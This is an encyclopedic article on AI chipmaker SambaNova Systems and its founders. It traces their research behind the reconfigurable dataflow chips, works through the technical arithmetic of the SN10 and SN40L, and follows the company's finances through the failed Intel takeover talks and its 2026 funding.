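# SambaNova Systems and its founders: Rodrigo Liang, Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré

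## The three founders and the idea of a reconfigurable chip, up to 2019

SambaNova Systems is a Californian company that designs chips for artificial intelligence and sells them in complete racks, along with the software that runs AI models on them. The company's chip, the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU), has circuits that software can rearrange to follow the structure of a particular model. Most AI runs on a different kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), and most GPUs come from Nvidia.

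Rodrigo Liang, a former Oracle chip executive, founded SambaNova in Palo Alto in 2017 with two Stanford professors, Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré. The company's 2026 press releases give nearby San Jose as its headquarters. Liang is chief executive, and SambaNova's *About us* lists Olukotun as chief technologist and Ré as a co-founder, with no current title. *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026) reports that the executive chairman is Lip-Bu Tan, who also runs Intel. Investors valued the company at $11 billion in July 2026.

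### The founders

Olukotun had disagreed with the chip industry's approach once before. In the mid-1990s, manufacturers gained speed by making a single processor more and more complex. In *Making Parallelism Easy*, a talk about his career, Olukotun (2022) put the yearly gain in single-processor performance at 50%. He thought the approach would eventually stop working. His Hydra project at Stanford fitted four simple processors into the chip area of one complex one. The complex processor beat a single Hydra processor by 30 to 50% on ordinary sequential programs. Hydra was 1.5 to 2 times as fast on programs that split into large independent threads, but somebody had to write programs that way.

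Olukotun had failed to persuade the industry with papers, prototypes and talks at Intel, Sun Microsystems and IBM, so in 1999 he founded Afara Websystems to build the chip himself. Afara aimed at internet data centers that were short of power and space, and it promised ten times the performance per watt. It planned to sell whole systems with software included, because the margins were better than on bare chips. SambaNova would later sell its own chips the same way. After the dot-com crash, Afara's investors wanted their money out, and Sun bought the company in 2002. Sun finished Afara's design, code-named Niagara, as a chip with eight cores and 32 threads that drew 63 watts. Multicore processors became the industry norm, and Niagara's successors later powered Oracle's servers, as Stanford Data Science's *Kunle Olukotun* records.

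Liang was a vice-president at Sun, where he worked on Niagara. According to his speaker biography for the R.AI.SE Summit, he moved to Oracle when it acquired Sun in 2010. There he became senior vice president for custom chips and SPARC processors, the family that included Niagara. His group released 12 major designs. Liang has a bachelor's and a master's degree in electrical engineering from Stanford but was never a professor there, although some press reports describe all three founders as Stanford professors.

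Ré's background was in databases. The MacArthur Foundation's *Christopher Ré* attributes the fellowship he won in 2015, at 36, largely to DeepDive, a system that extracted facts from text and illustrations that ordinary databases could not process. Scientists used it to find interactions between genes and drugs, and a US defense research program used it to trace human trafficking. DeepDive led to a company, Lattice, which Ré founded with Michael Cafarella, according to the University of Michigan's *Apple acquires “dark data” startup Lattice* (2017). Apple confirmed in May 2017, the year SambaNova began, that it had bought Lattice, as Rao reported in *Apple Just Acquired This Little-Known Artificial Intelligence Startup* (2017). Ré has co-founded four companies based on his research, according to a profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI.

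Stanford Data Science's *Christopher Re* traces SambaNova partly to Ré's work on making machine learning faster, some of which he did with Olukotun. In his talk, Olukotun explained that the time needed to train a model is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Engineers normally synchronize parallel processors so that none overwrites another's work. The two professors showed that a learning algorithm could tolerate such collisions, although an exact calculation such as a payroll could not. Without the synchronization, each step ran faster and accuracy hardly suffered. This tolerance for collisions was an argument for designing hardware around the software.

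### Training, inference and the limits of memory

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training sets those weights in many passes over many examples. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. SambaNova's first systems were mainly for training, and its current ones are for inference.

Inference with a language model has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot generate these tokens in parallel because each depends on the ones before it. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for the earlier text at each step, the system stores them in the KV cache and reads them again for every new token.

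A computer has to store all of this data, and its fastest memory is small. SRAM, which is on the chip itself, is the fastest, and a chip typically has between a few megabytes and hundreds of megabytes of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in the same package, holds tens or hundreds of gigabytes. DDR, the ordinary memory of servers, can hold terabytes but delivers data much more slowly. A GPU for AI relies mostly on the first two, while SambaNova's later SN40L chip uses all three.

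Take a model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. That makes 14 gigabytes, far too much for SRAM, so the chip must fetch every weight from outside for each token it writes. For a single request this sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, the ceiling is 1,800 ÷ 14, or about 129 tokens per second. Engineers call such work memory-bound, because more calculating power does not raise the ceiling. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires about 14 billion operations. A chip that can do 300 trillion operations a second finishes those in a twentieth of a millisecond, then is idle for almost eight milliseconds while the next round of weights arrives.

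Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same chip reads the weights once for all 1,000, which takes eight milliseconds, but needs about 47 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026) describes this difference by calling prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound. Decode also takes up much of the working time of systems in service, according to Peddie's *SambaNova scales dataflow for AI inference* (2026).

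The ceiling depends on how many bytes the chip must read per token. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles it. A long conversation lowers it because the chip must also read the KV cache. If the cache has grown to 2 gigabytes, the chip reads 16 gigabytes per token and cannot exceed about 112 tokens per second. An operator can also serve ten users from one reading of the weights, which multiplies the total output but does not change each user's ceiling. Speculative decoding gets around the ceiling by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

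### One operation after another, or all at once

A neural network is a chain of operations, each feeding the next. A GPU usually runs them in turn, as separate small programs called kernels. It loads the data and weights for the first operation, calculates the result, writes it to memory, and then reads it back to start the second operation. Olukotun's talk used a chain of five operations from an image-recognition network. Such a chain has four intermediate results, each written once and read once, so the GPU makes eight transfers of data that is needed only within the chain.

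Dataflow removes those trips. The compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, gives each of the five operations its own patch of the chip and connects the patches in the order the model runs them. Data streams through the patches as on an assembly line, so while the fifth patch finishes one image, the first is already working on a later one. The wiring does much of the work that a stream of instructions does in a conventional processor. Olukotun also stressed this difference in an October 2025 podcast interview, TWIML's *Dataflow Computing for AI Inference with Kunle Olukotun*.

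GPU programmers can get some of the same benefit by combining several operations into one kernel, which is called operator fusion. Dataflow execution fuses operations by default, over much longer stretches of the model.

How much this saves depends on the job. Training handles many examples at once, so the intermediate results are large and keeping them on the chip avoids a lot of memory traffic. When a model decodes for one user, they take up only a few kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the weights. Dataflow cannot raise the maximum decoding speed, since the weights must still be read from off-chip memory, but it can help a chip run closer to that limit by removing the pauses between kernels, when the memory is idle.

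### Plasticine and Spatial

The design behind SambaNova's chips came out of Olukotun's group at Stanford. In *Accelerating Innovation*, a set of slides for a White House event, Liang (2022) traced the company to Stanford and to research funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The central paper, *Plasticine*, by Prabhakar, Zhang and colleagues, appeared in 2017, the year the company was founded. It proposed a chip halfway between two existing kinds. A fixed-function chip (an ASIC) does one job very efficiently, but is so expensive to design that it is worth making only for the most widespread applications. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) lets its user rewire the logic after manufacture, down to single bits, but the programmable wiring takes up over 60% of the chip's area and power.

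Plasticine is reconfigurable in bigger pieces. It has 64 pattern compute units and 64 pattern memory units in a grid connected by switches. Each compute unit is a pipeline of six stages, and each stage handles 16 numbers in parallel, so the whole chip has 6,144 small arithmetic units. Each memory unit has 256 kilobytes of SRAM, for a total of 16 megabytes across the chip, and simple circuits for calculating addresses. Prabhakar and colleagues kept address calculations out of the compute units because they need only one number at a time and would have wasted the units' width.

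The program runs without a central controller. In the assembly-line mode, a unit starts when its input has arrived and there is room downstream for its output. A memory unit can keep two or more copies of a buffer, so one operation can fill one copy while the next operation empties another.

The "patterns" in the names are four common kinds of computation. Map applies a function to every item in a collection, and FlatMap does the same but may return several results per item, or none. Fold combines the items into one, as a sum does. HashReduce groups the items and combines those in each group. Multiplying two matrices is a Map over all the positions in the answer with a Fold inside it, because each position is a sum of products. When a program is written in this form, the compiler can identify which steps are independent and which data the program will need again. It can then lay the program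 out on the grid in a few minutes, while doing the same for an FPGA can take hours.

The paper's main result was up to 76.9 times the performance per watt of an FPGA. This was the best case among programs that included matrix multiplication, a database query and the pricing of stock options. It came from a detailed simulation, since the group had not manufactured the chip. The paper had started from the inefficiency of FPGAs, and a lead over them is weak evidence that the design could beat GPUs, as a company selling AI hardware would need to do. SambaNova's first chip kept the design's two kinds of unit and their names.

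The group also needed a way to program such chips. Koeplinger, Feldman and colleagues argued in *Spatial* (2018) that poor programming tools had held back the adoption of reconfigurable hardware. Hardware description languages, they wrote, made programmers work at too low a level, and the easier tools mixed ideas from software and hardware in an ad hoc way. They designed a language, also called Spatial, in which the programmer specifies where data is stored and which loops may run in parallel. For example, a program to multiply two long lists of numbers pairwise and add up the products keeps the lists in external memory, loads one block of each at a time into SRAM, sums the products for that block, and adds the result to a running total. The compiler turns this into a pipeline and arranges the on-chip memory to feed it.

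Koeplinger and colleagues tested Spatial on an FPGA rented from Amazon. They reported that Spatial programs were on average 42% shorter than those for a commercial tool and ran 2.9 times as fast. The same source code could also target Plasticine's class of chip. For a startup, this was perhaps as valuable as the hardware design, because customers would have models written for GPUs and little interest in learning how the chip was wired.

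### The Software 2.0 argument

The founders thought the world needed such a machine because of Software 2.0. Instead of writing the rules, as in traditional software, a person supplies examples, and a training procedure finds the rules in the form of weights. Olukotun's favorite example was Google's translation system, which shrank from 500,000 lines of conventional code to 500 lines that describe a dataflow graph.

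Olukotun made the case for new hardware in a 2018 keynote at ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference (abstract on ISCA's *Keynotes* page), and again that year at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. In the abstract of *Designing Computer Systems for Software 2.0*, he argued that if learned models were to go on replacing written code, they would need powerful, efficient and flexible computers, with algorithms, languages, compilers and chips designed together.

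Efficiency came first because cooling and electricity supply limit the power a chip can draw. Power is the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, so a designer who wants more operations per second has to use less energy on each. Specialized circuits do that, and Olukotun showed a gap in energy efficiency of about a thousandfold between general-purpose processors and dedicated chips. But a dedicated chip would not be flexible enough, because a new processor takes years to develop and researchers were changing their models much faster than that. With a reconfigurable chip, a new model would need a new layout from the compiler but no new silicon.

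Ré's version, written with Ratner and Hancock, treated labeled training data as the scarce resource and mentioned hardware only in passing. In *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0* (Ratner, Hancock and Ré, 2018), they proposed that experts write rough labeling rules, which software would combine into training sets. But they also made an observation that bears directly on chips. Neural networks, they wrote, are fairly uniform compared with traditional programs. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and their running times and memory needs are predictable.

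That uniformity both helps and hurts SambaNova. It makes programs predictable enough for a compiler to plan the whole layout before they start, and without that a dataflow chip would be hard to use. But if nearly every program consists mostly of matrix multiplication, that is the kind of widespread application for which *Plasticine* conceded that a fixed chip can be worthwhile. Google was already running its own models on such chips, and GPUs were programmable enough to keep up with most changes in model design.

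The case for reconfiguring rested on how much models would change around those multiplications. In *Accelerating AI Systems*, Olukotun (2022) expected them to change a great deal, growing to a terabyte in size, with many weights at zero and irregular paths through the computation. These changes would strain conventional processors. His forecast of size held up well. Some models also became irregular, using only some of their parts for each token, but GPUs came to run those too.

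## Chips for training and for many small models, 2020 to 2024

SambaNova designed its first chip, the SN10, mainly for training, though it could also run inference. Cutress reported in *SambaNova Breaks Cover* (2020) that the company had been selling the chip to selected customers for over a year before announcing it in December 2020. The smallest product, the DataScale SN10-8R, took up a quarter of a rack and held eight chips, an AMD host processor and 12 terabytes of DDR memory. The SN30 came later.

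The SN10 had no HBM, and each chip read its DDR memory at 153 gigabytes per second. That speed would limit decoding with a 14-gigabyte model to about 11 tokens per second. Slow memory limits training much less, because each reading of the weights serves a whole batch of examples. SambaNova promoted the size of the memory and advertised training for models with 100 billion weights.

The first customers SambaNova named were US national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. Argonne used the system for research on cancer and COVID-19. In insideHPC's *SambaNova Systems Announces SambaNova DataScale* (2020), Argonne's Rick Stevens praised its ability to train and run large and small models at the same time, and said it improved on GPUs by "orders of magnitude". The company's own figures show a much smaller improvement. SambaNova's *Benchmark notes* give 28,800 training samples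 per second on BERT-Large, an early language model, against 20,086 for Nvidia's DGX A100, making SambaNova's system 1.4 times as fast. For inference, they list a sevenfold lead in both throughput and latency, the time to answer. But the latency figures are the throughput figures inverted (at 8,632 samples per second, one sample takes 0.116 milliseconds), so they are not a separate result.

### The missing MLPerf results

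For the inference comparison, SambaNova compared its in-house measurement with a published Nvidia result from MLPerf, the industry's common benchmark. MLPerf's training tests measure how fast a system trains a given model to a target accuracy, according to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026). SambaNova was a founding member of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, according to eeNews Europe's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf*. When Cutress asked about MLPerf in 2020, the company said it was focusing on its customers and would get to it at some point.

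In April 2025, XPU.pub's *SambaNova Retreats from Training, Bets on Inference Services* questioned the chips' effectiveness because SambaNova had never disclosed MLPerf results. The criticism still held for training in June 2026. MLCommons' *CORRECTION* lists all 24 organizations with results in that month's training round, and SambaNova is not among them. By then the company had given up training, so MLPerf's inference tests would matter more to its customers.

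Without results from these benchmarks, a buyer has to rely mostly on comparisons that SambaNova designed. The company's absence does not prove that its chips are slow. Rivals also choose their tests, and in November 2026 only Nvidia's platform had a result on every training benchmark. But cost is a weak reason for staying out, since the 24 organizations that took part in June included tinycorp, a much smaller startup.

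### A private model for every company

After ChatGPT appeared, Liang's pitch shifted from training speed to customers' ownership of their models. In Celesta's *NextGen Tech Leader* (2023), an interview published by one of SambaNova's investors, he said that companies had decades of data they could not show to an outside AI provider because of privacy, intellectual property or regulation. SambaNova was targeting the world's 2,000 largest companies and government agencies. He said each of them needed "their own private GPT", which it could train on its own data and fully control. SambaNova would deliver the hardware, software and models as one appliance behind the customer's firewall. In a press release two months later, SambaNova (2024) promised that customers would keep ownership of their adapted models "in perpetuity".

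Liang also considered ever-larger models unsustainable. He expected an enterprise to use about 150 smaller ones for different tasks, with routing software in front to make them look like one, according to The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits LLM Collective Against Monolithic AI Models* (2024). This forecast is separate from the claim about owning models, because a company can own a model of any size if it may download the weights and has a machine that can run them. SambaNova's next chip depended much more heavily on the forecast than on the claim about ownership.

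### How the SN40L works

SambaNova announced the SN40L in September 2023. *SambaNova SN40L* (Prabhakar, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes the chip in detail. Prabhakar was also the first author of the *Plasticine* paper, and Olukotun co-authored both. The SN40L has 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units on two pieces of silicon in one package, while Plasticine had 64 of each unit.

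For matrix multiplication, a compute unit works as a grid of small multipliers. One matrix streams in from the left and the other from the top, and each cell adds up one entry of the product. For most other operations, the unit works as a pipeline, like the units in Plasticine.

Each memory unit holds half a megabyte and can take in data in one order while sending it out in another. This lets the chip perform operations such as a transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, without a separate step.

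The compiler starts from a model written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework, and joins its operations into a few large kernels. Within each kernel, it gives more compute units to the operations that need more computation, so that no stage holds up the rest. It places memory units between the stages as buffers, grouping several where one would be too small or too slow, and then routes the connections. It also plans memory use in advance, so that space can be reused once the program no longer needs the data stored there. If a model does not fit in HBM, the compiler moves data to DDR, starting with the data that generates the least traffic.

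Each chip has 520 megabytes of SRAM, 64 gigabytes of HBM and up to 1.5 terabytes of DDR. The SN10 had no HBM. Adding it, with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, raised the maximum decoding speed for a 14-gigabyte model from 11 tokens per second to 129.

### What fusion gained

Prabhakar and colleagues illustrated fusion with a Monarch FFT decomposition. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and some models for very long sequences rely on it. The Monarch method turns the transform into small matrix multiplications with simpler steps in between. The example comes from FlashFFTConv, a 2023 paper that Ré, SambaNova's third founder, wrote with Fu, Kumbong and Nguyen. A simplified version has four steps: a matrix multiplication, an element-by-element multiplication, a transpose and another matrix multiplication.

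The chip's speed in this example depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from off-chip memory. Nvidia's A100 GPU can do about 300 trillion operations and read about 2 trillion bytes per second, so it needs 150 operations per byte to run at full capacity. Running the four steps separately gives only 39.5, which would keep the A100 at about a quarter of its capacity. Fusing the first three steps raises the figure to 102.6, or about two-thirds of capacity. Fusing all four raises it to 410.4, and memory is no longer the limit. The SN40L needs about 354 because it has more computing power for each byte of bandwidth, so only fusing all four steps would let it run at full capacity.

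A GPU has trouble with the full version because the transpose requires each processor to use values that others hold, and the processors can exchange those values only through a shared cache or HBM. Programmers get around some of these obstacles by writing fused kernels by hand. Ré co-authored two of the examples that Prabhakar and colleagues cite, FlashFFTConv and FlashAttention, so his academic work was helping GPUs catch up in operation fusion, the feature that distinguished SambaNova's chips. SambaNova's remaining advantage was automation. Its compiler commonly fused more than 20 operations, with occasional hints from a programmer, while conventional fusion covered one to five.

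Across a set of training and inference jobs, Prabhakar and colleagues reported that fusion made the SN40L 2 to 13 times as fast. The baseline was the same chip running every operation separately, which a dataflow chip is not designed to do, so these figures do not compare the SN40L with GPUs. The FFT program ran 13 times as fast, while training and prefill ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. In decode, where each kernel finishes very quickly, much of the benefit came from letting the chip start its own kernels instead of waiting for the host processor. That change alone made decode 1.4 to 8 times as fast, but training and prefill at most 1.1 times as fast.

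The comparison with GPUs depends on memory bandwidth. Prabhakar and colleagues wrote that the SN40L used over 85% of its HBM bandwidth in decode, while the best software on Nvidia's H100 rarely got above 50%. They also measured three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16 chips. The smallest, with 8 billion weights, generated 1,042 tokens per second for one user. Each token requires reading all 16 gigabytes of weights, and 16 chips can read 28.8 terabytes per second, so the maximum is 1,800 tokens per second. The measured speed was about 58% of that. The 85% figure probably covers only the time when weights are being read, not the time the chips spend exchanging results.

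The largest Llama model, with 405 billion weights, ran at 129 tokens per second, which Prabhakar and colleagues called the fastest in the world at the time. Its weights take up 810 gigabytes, and reading them all for each token would ordinarily limit the speed to 36 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, which also works on GPUs, made the higher speed possible.

In *SambaNova tackles AI's memory wall*, Peddie also describes SambaNova's comparison of the hardware used for each result. For the Llama model with 70 billion weights, SambaNova counted 16 of its own chips and 576 from Groq, a rival that keeps all the weights in SRAM. Peddie cautions that these counts rest on SambaNova's assumptions and do not replace an independent test.

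### 150 models in one machine

SambaNova called its collection of small models a Composition of Experts. The research version, Samba-CoE, has 150 experts. Each is a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, further trained for a field such as coding, mathematics or translation. A router, itself a model of the same size, picks an expert for each prompt. The chips copy that expert from DDR to HBM and run it. Experts stay in HBM until space runs out, and then the one that has been idle longest is removed.

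The 150 experts have just over a trillion weights in total, but a single model with 7 billion weights answers each prompt, so the total mainly measures how much the system stores. The commercial version, Samba-1, had 54 models and 1.3 trillion weights when it launched in February 2024. SambaNova said in its press release that Samba-1 "rivals GPT-4". Liang told The Next Platform that users could also ask a second expert to check the first one's answer. He aimed to sell the system to 100 of the 500 largest US companies that year. At the time, SambaNova had dozens of paying customers.

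The three kinds of memory make such a collection practical. At 14 gigabytes each, 150 experts need 2.1 terabytes. A node of eight SN40L chips has 512 gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 36 experts, but its 12 terabytes of DDR can hold all 150. The node copies data from DDR to HBM at over a terabyte per second, so copying an expert takes about 14 milliseconds. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs, has to fetch an expert from the host processor's memory at 64 gigabytes per second, which takes about 220 milliseconds.

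Prabhakar and colleagues reported that the SN40L node was 3.7 times as fast as a DGX H100 and 6.6 times as fast as the older DGX A100. They measured the SambaNova side on real hardware, but estimated the Nvidia side from published model speeds and data sheets. Both headline figures come from the case that suits SambaNova best, in which eight prompts arrive together, may each need a different expert and ask for only 20 tokens. The lead shrinks in the other cases:

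| Speedup of the SN40L node | DGX H100, 20 tokens | DGX H100, 200 tokens | DGX A100, 20 tokens | DGX A100, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prompts, experts copied in | 3.7× | 2.7× | 6.6× | 4.2× |
| One prompt, expert copied in | 2.8× | 2.6× | 4.8× | 3.9× |
| All experts already in HBM | 1.5× | 2.3× | 2.0× | 3.2× |

The last row applies to collections of fewer than about 50 experts, which fit in the GPUs' own HBM, so the advantage there comes from dataflow alone. The additional gain for larger collections depends on how often the machine switches models and how many tokens it generates between switches. *Composition of Experts* (Jain, Raju and colleagues, 2024), another SambaNova paper, gives 233 milliseconds to load a slightly larger expert on a DGX H100 and about 3 milliseconds to generate each token. At those speeds, loading would take about 80% of the total time for a 20-token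 answer, 28% for 200 tokens and less than 4% for 2,000.

Prabhakar and colleagues also reported that one SN40L node could replace 19 DGX H100 servers. That figure is for 850 experts, the most that the node's DDR can hold. Jain and colleagues repeat it for a collection of 150 experts, but those would fit in the HBM of four servers. The comparison is also based only on storage capacity, and 19 servers could serve far more users at once than one node.

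### What became of the small models

Constant switching is worthwhile only if the best model differs from prompt to prompt in a way that a router can predict. Jain and colleagues tested this with five openly available general-purpose models. They labeled each prompt with the model that had answered it best, but found no discernible pattern, and similar prompts had quite different best models. They therefore trained the router to recognize 13 categories, such as law, coding or Thai, and assigned the best model to each. The router picked the right category 98% of the time, but the composition did worse than individual models on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A second version recovered most of the loss by sending prompts whose category was uncertain to the best generalist.

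That second version scored 62.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 60.4. But it used an average of 70 billion weights per prompt, and the two largest of its five models had 70 and 72 billion, so more than nine prompts in ten must have gone to one of those two. All five models together take up about 370 gigabytes, which fits in the HBM of either company's eight-chip machine, so SambaNova's best evidence for the quality of a composition came from a system that hardly needed DDR.

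Meanwhile, large models were gaining the main advantage of small ones, which is that they need less computation for each token. A mixture of experts is a single model, trained as a whole, that uses only some of its parts for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). A company could now download one very capable general-purpose model and run only a fraction of it for each token. MLPerf added its first test of such a model in August 2024, according to MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations* (2024), and it added two more to its training tests in June 2026.

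SambaNova's memory design helps much less with these models. Samba-CoE chooses an expert once per answer, but a mixture of experts chooses again for every token. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek V3 reads 74 gigabytes for each token. If all of that came from DDR at a terabyte per second, the model could write no more than about 14 tokens per second, so in practice the weights have to be in HBM. Prabhakar and colleagues had pointed out that the two ideas could be combined by using a mixture of experts as one of the models in a composition. They can, but a router is much less useful for choosing among a few strong generalists than among 150 specialists.

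The forecast of 150 small models did not end up describing SambaNova's main business. Samba-1 grew to over 90 experts, according to Intel Capital's *The Future of Enterprise AI with SambaNova*, but by August 2026 SambaNova was advertising that it powered "the world's largest AI models". Liang still argued for ownership, and in McKinsey's *Preparing for tomorrow’s agentic workforce* he stressed that companies with private data were not limited to small models on their own premises.

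The DDR also became useful for AI agents that call several models during a task. The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits Its Engineering Against Nvidia For Agentic AI* describes how the newer SN50 chip keeps models and their stored context in nearby memory and swaps them in as needed. Sacra's *SambaNova Systems* puts the switching time at microseconds. The SN40L copies about one megabyte per microsecond, so a switch that fast would be possible only between models already in HBM.

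## From staff cuts and sale talks to an $11 billion valuation, 2024 to 2026

SambaNova paid for its chips with venture capital. Walden International, a venture firm founded by Lip-Bu Tan, co-led SambaNova's first large funding round, a $56 million Series A in 2018. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the $676 million Series D in April 2021. SambaNova said the deal valued it at more than $5 billion and took its total funding past $1 billion, and it called itself the best-funded AI startup in the world.

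Sales did not live up to that valuation. Customers mostly wanted Nvidia's chips, which suit a wider range of AI work, according to Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025). In May 2024 Tan, who had chaired the board since 2017, became executive chairman, an operational role, and SambaNova spoke of "rocketship growth" when it announced the appointment. Three people told Reuters that the company had been about to run out of cash at some point before the layoffs of April 2025. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a growing company can spend more than it earns, but SambaNova published no revenue figures that would confirm the growth.

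### Cloud inference and the layoffs

In 2024 SambaNova opened a cloud service that ran openly available models on its SN40L chips, so developers could send requests over the internet without buying a rack. XPU.pub pointed out that this spared customers a large payment to an unfamiliar vendor and the work of adapting models to an unusual chip. A cloud is also easier for the supplier to support, because its own staff can do the difficult work. Customers who buy chips need polished programming tools and engineers to help them.

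In April 2025 SambaNova pulled back from training AI models, which let it drop a lot of software. EE Times, as summarized by XPU.pub, reported that the company was laying off 15% of its workforce.

The official notices support the scale of the cut but can't confirm the exact percentage without a figure for total staff. US employers generally have to notify the state before a mass layoff, and LayoffTracker's *SambaNova Systems layoffs in 2025* lists notices covering 77 people in California, 8 in Washington and 16 in Oregon. If the 77 made up 15% of the staff, SambaNova had about 510 employees. LayoffTracker adds the three notices to get 101, which would imply about 670 employees. The 101 may count some people twice, because a remote worker can appear in both the notice for the office and the notice for their home state.

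SambaNova expanded its inference business partly through local operators. ABI Research's *AI Data Center Semiconductor Market Consolidation* lists 2025 agreements with OVHcloud in France, Infercom in Germany, Argyll in the United Kingdom and SCX in Australia. Most of these were for "sovereign" clouds, which keep data and computing under one country's control. Amazon's cloud customers could also buy SambaNova's service through Amazon's marketplace.

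### The sale to Intel that did not happen

SambaNova was still short of money after these agreements. It looked for new investors in 2025 but found few, two people told Reuters. Bankers thought the company was worth $2 billion to $3 billion at most. Over the summer, Tan, who had been Intel's chief executive since March, asked Intel to consider a deal.

Public information about the price and progress of Intel's talks with SambaNova comes from unnamed sources. On October 30, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) described preliminary discussions at a price probably below $5 billion. By December 10, according to one of Reuters' sources, the companies had signed a non-binding term sheet, an outline of a deal that either side can still abandon.

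Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Intel Is Said to Near $1.6 Billion Deal for Chip Firm SambaNova* (2025) reported that Intel was in advanced talks to pay about $1.6 billion including debt and could reach a deal in January. Because that figure included what SambaNova owed, its shareholders would have received less. Even the full amount was under a third of the 2021 valuation. WIRED had reported the term sheet shortly before, without a price. heise's *Intel's acquisition of SambaNova for 1.6 billion likely close to completion* noted that WIRED and Bloomberg did not cite each other. That makes the reports somewhat stronger, although both newsrooms could have spoken to the same people.

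On January 21, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026) reported that SambaNova was looking for $300 million to $500 million from investors instead.

The companies confirmed very little of this. In December SambaNova told Reuters that it was "always exploring strategic options" and had recently secured more funding, but would not discuss Intel. Intel declined to comment. In February a SambaNova representative said a merger was "not in discussion at this stage", according to Techstrong.it, and neither company would talk about the failed negotiations.

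Nobody has established why the talks failed. Reuters reported in *Intel looks to put millions more into SambaNova startup* (2026) that it was unable to find out. The analyst Jon Peddie thought Intel valued the technology but lacked the financial conviction to buy it. Intel had lost $19 billion in 2024. In *OK, no wedding, but can we still date?*, Peddie described the later partnership as a way to get access to SambaNova's customers without paying the full price. Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester similarly told CIO Dive that a smaller investment let the companies prove the technology without the distraction of a takeover, and that Intel might still buy SambaNova once it was stronger.

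Another possible reason is resistance inside Intel, where Reuters reported disagreement about the case for buying SambaNova. Or SambaNova may have found a better offer. Bloomberg reported in December that it had signed term sheets with financial investors and might choose them over Intel. The funding SambaNova announced in February is consistent with that explanation, but also with Intel hesitating first and SambaNova then having to find money elsewhere. Bloomberg's January report that the company was seeking funds after the talks stalled slightly favors the second explanation.

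### Tan's two companies

Tan was on both sides of the negotiation, as chairman of SambaNova and head of Intel, the likely buyer. Two venture firms linked to him, Walden and Celesta, had invested in SambaNova and would gain from a high price, while Intel's shareholders would gain from a low one. Soon after joining Intel, he took direct control of its investment arm, Intel Capital, which already owned part of SambaNova.

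Reuters reported that Tan had pitched Intel's board on buying SambaNova and another chip startup he chaired, Rivos. The board told him he had a conflict of interest over Rivos and no AI strategy that would justify buying it. After Meta showed interest in Rivos, Intel made an offer anyway, but Meta won with a higher bid. Two people also said that some Intel employees felt obliged to explore deals with Tan's companies to win his support. SemiAccurate's *Intel’s Purchase Of SambaNova Is A Terrible Idea* (2025) says that Tan was trying to sell both startups to Intel from around the time of his appointment. That claim relies on unnamed sources and comes from an outspoken opponent of the deal.

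Intel's main answer is that Tan recuses himself from decisions in which he has a personal interest. Its rules bar him from attending or voting in the relevant meetings of the board and Intel Capital's investment committee, two sources told Reuters. An Intel spokesperson confirmed he had stayed out of the discussions about the February 2026 partnership, Techstrong.it reported. Kevork Kechichian, who heads Intel's data center group, oversaw those talks, according to Fintool.

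This answer leaves two gaps. When Tan steps aside from an Intel Capital decision, the chief financial officer, David Zinsner, who reports to him, takes over. Recusal also covers only the decision, and Reuters reported that Tan proposed the failed purchase. Two governance experts told Reuters that Tan should have sold his holdings, put them in a blind trust or had the board set up a special committee. Fintool quotes a New York Times report that some former Intel executives were surprised the directors had not tried to limit his profits from such deals.

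There is also a case for the arrangement. Intel's board knew about Tan's investments when it hired him and hoped his connections would help revive the company. One of the two experts, Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, said a company should not have to give up good investments because its chief executive is well connected. Intel was also a SambaNova shareholder long before Tan took over.

Intel kept increasing its stake in SambaNova after the takeover talks ended. Corporate records reviewed by Reuters show that the stake rose from 6.8% in 2025 to 8.2% in February 2026, when Intel invested $35 million. Intel planned to invest another $15 million, bringing its stake to 9%. Rooprai reported for Reuters in July that US antitrust authorities had cleared the $35 million investment in May. SambaNova did not answer her question about the current size of the stake. Tan was still executive chairman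 of SambaNova in late June, when he disclosed that it might raise $800 million to $1 billion, Hess reported.

### From about $2 billion to $11 billion

The recovery began on February 24, 2026, when SambaNova (2026) announced a Series E of more than $350 million and its new SN50 chip. Vista Equity Partners, an investment firm that specializes in business software, led the round with Cambium Capital. SambaNova said it had closed 2025 with record revenue and bookings but gave no amounts.

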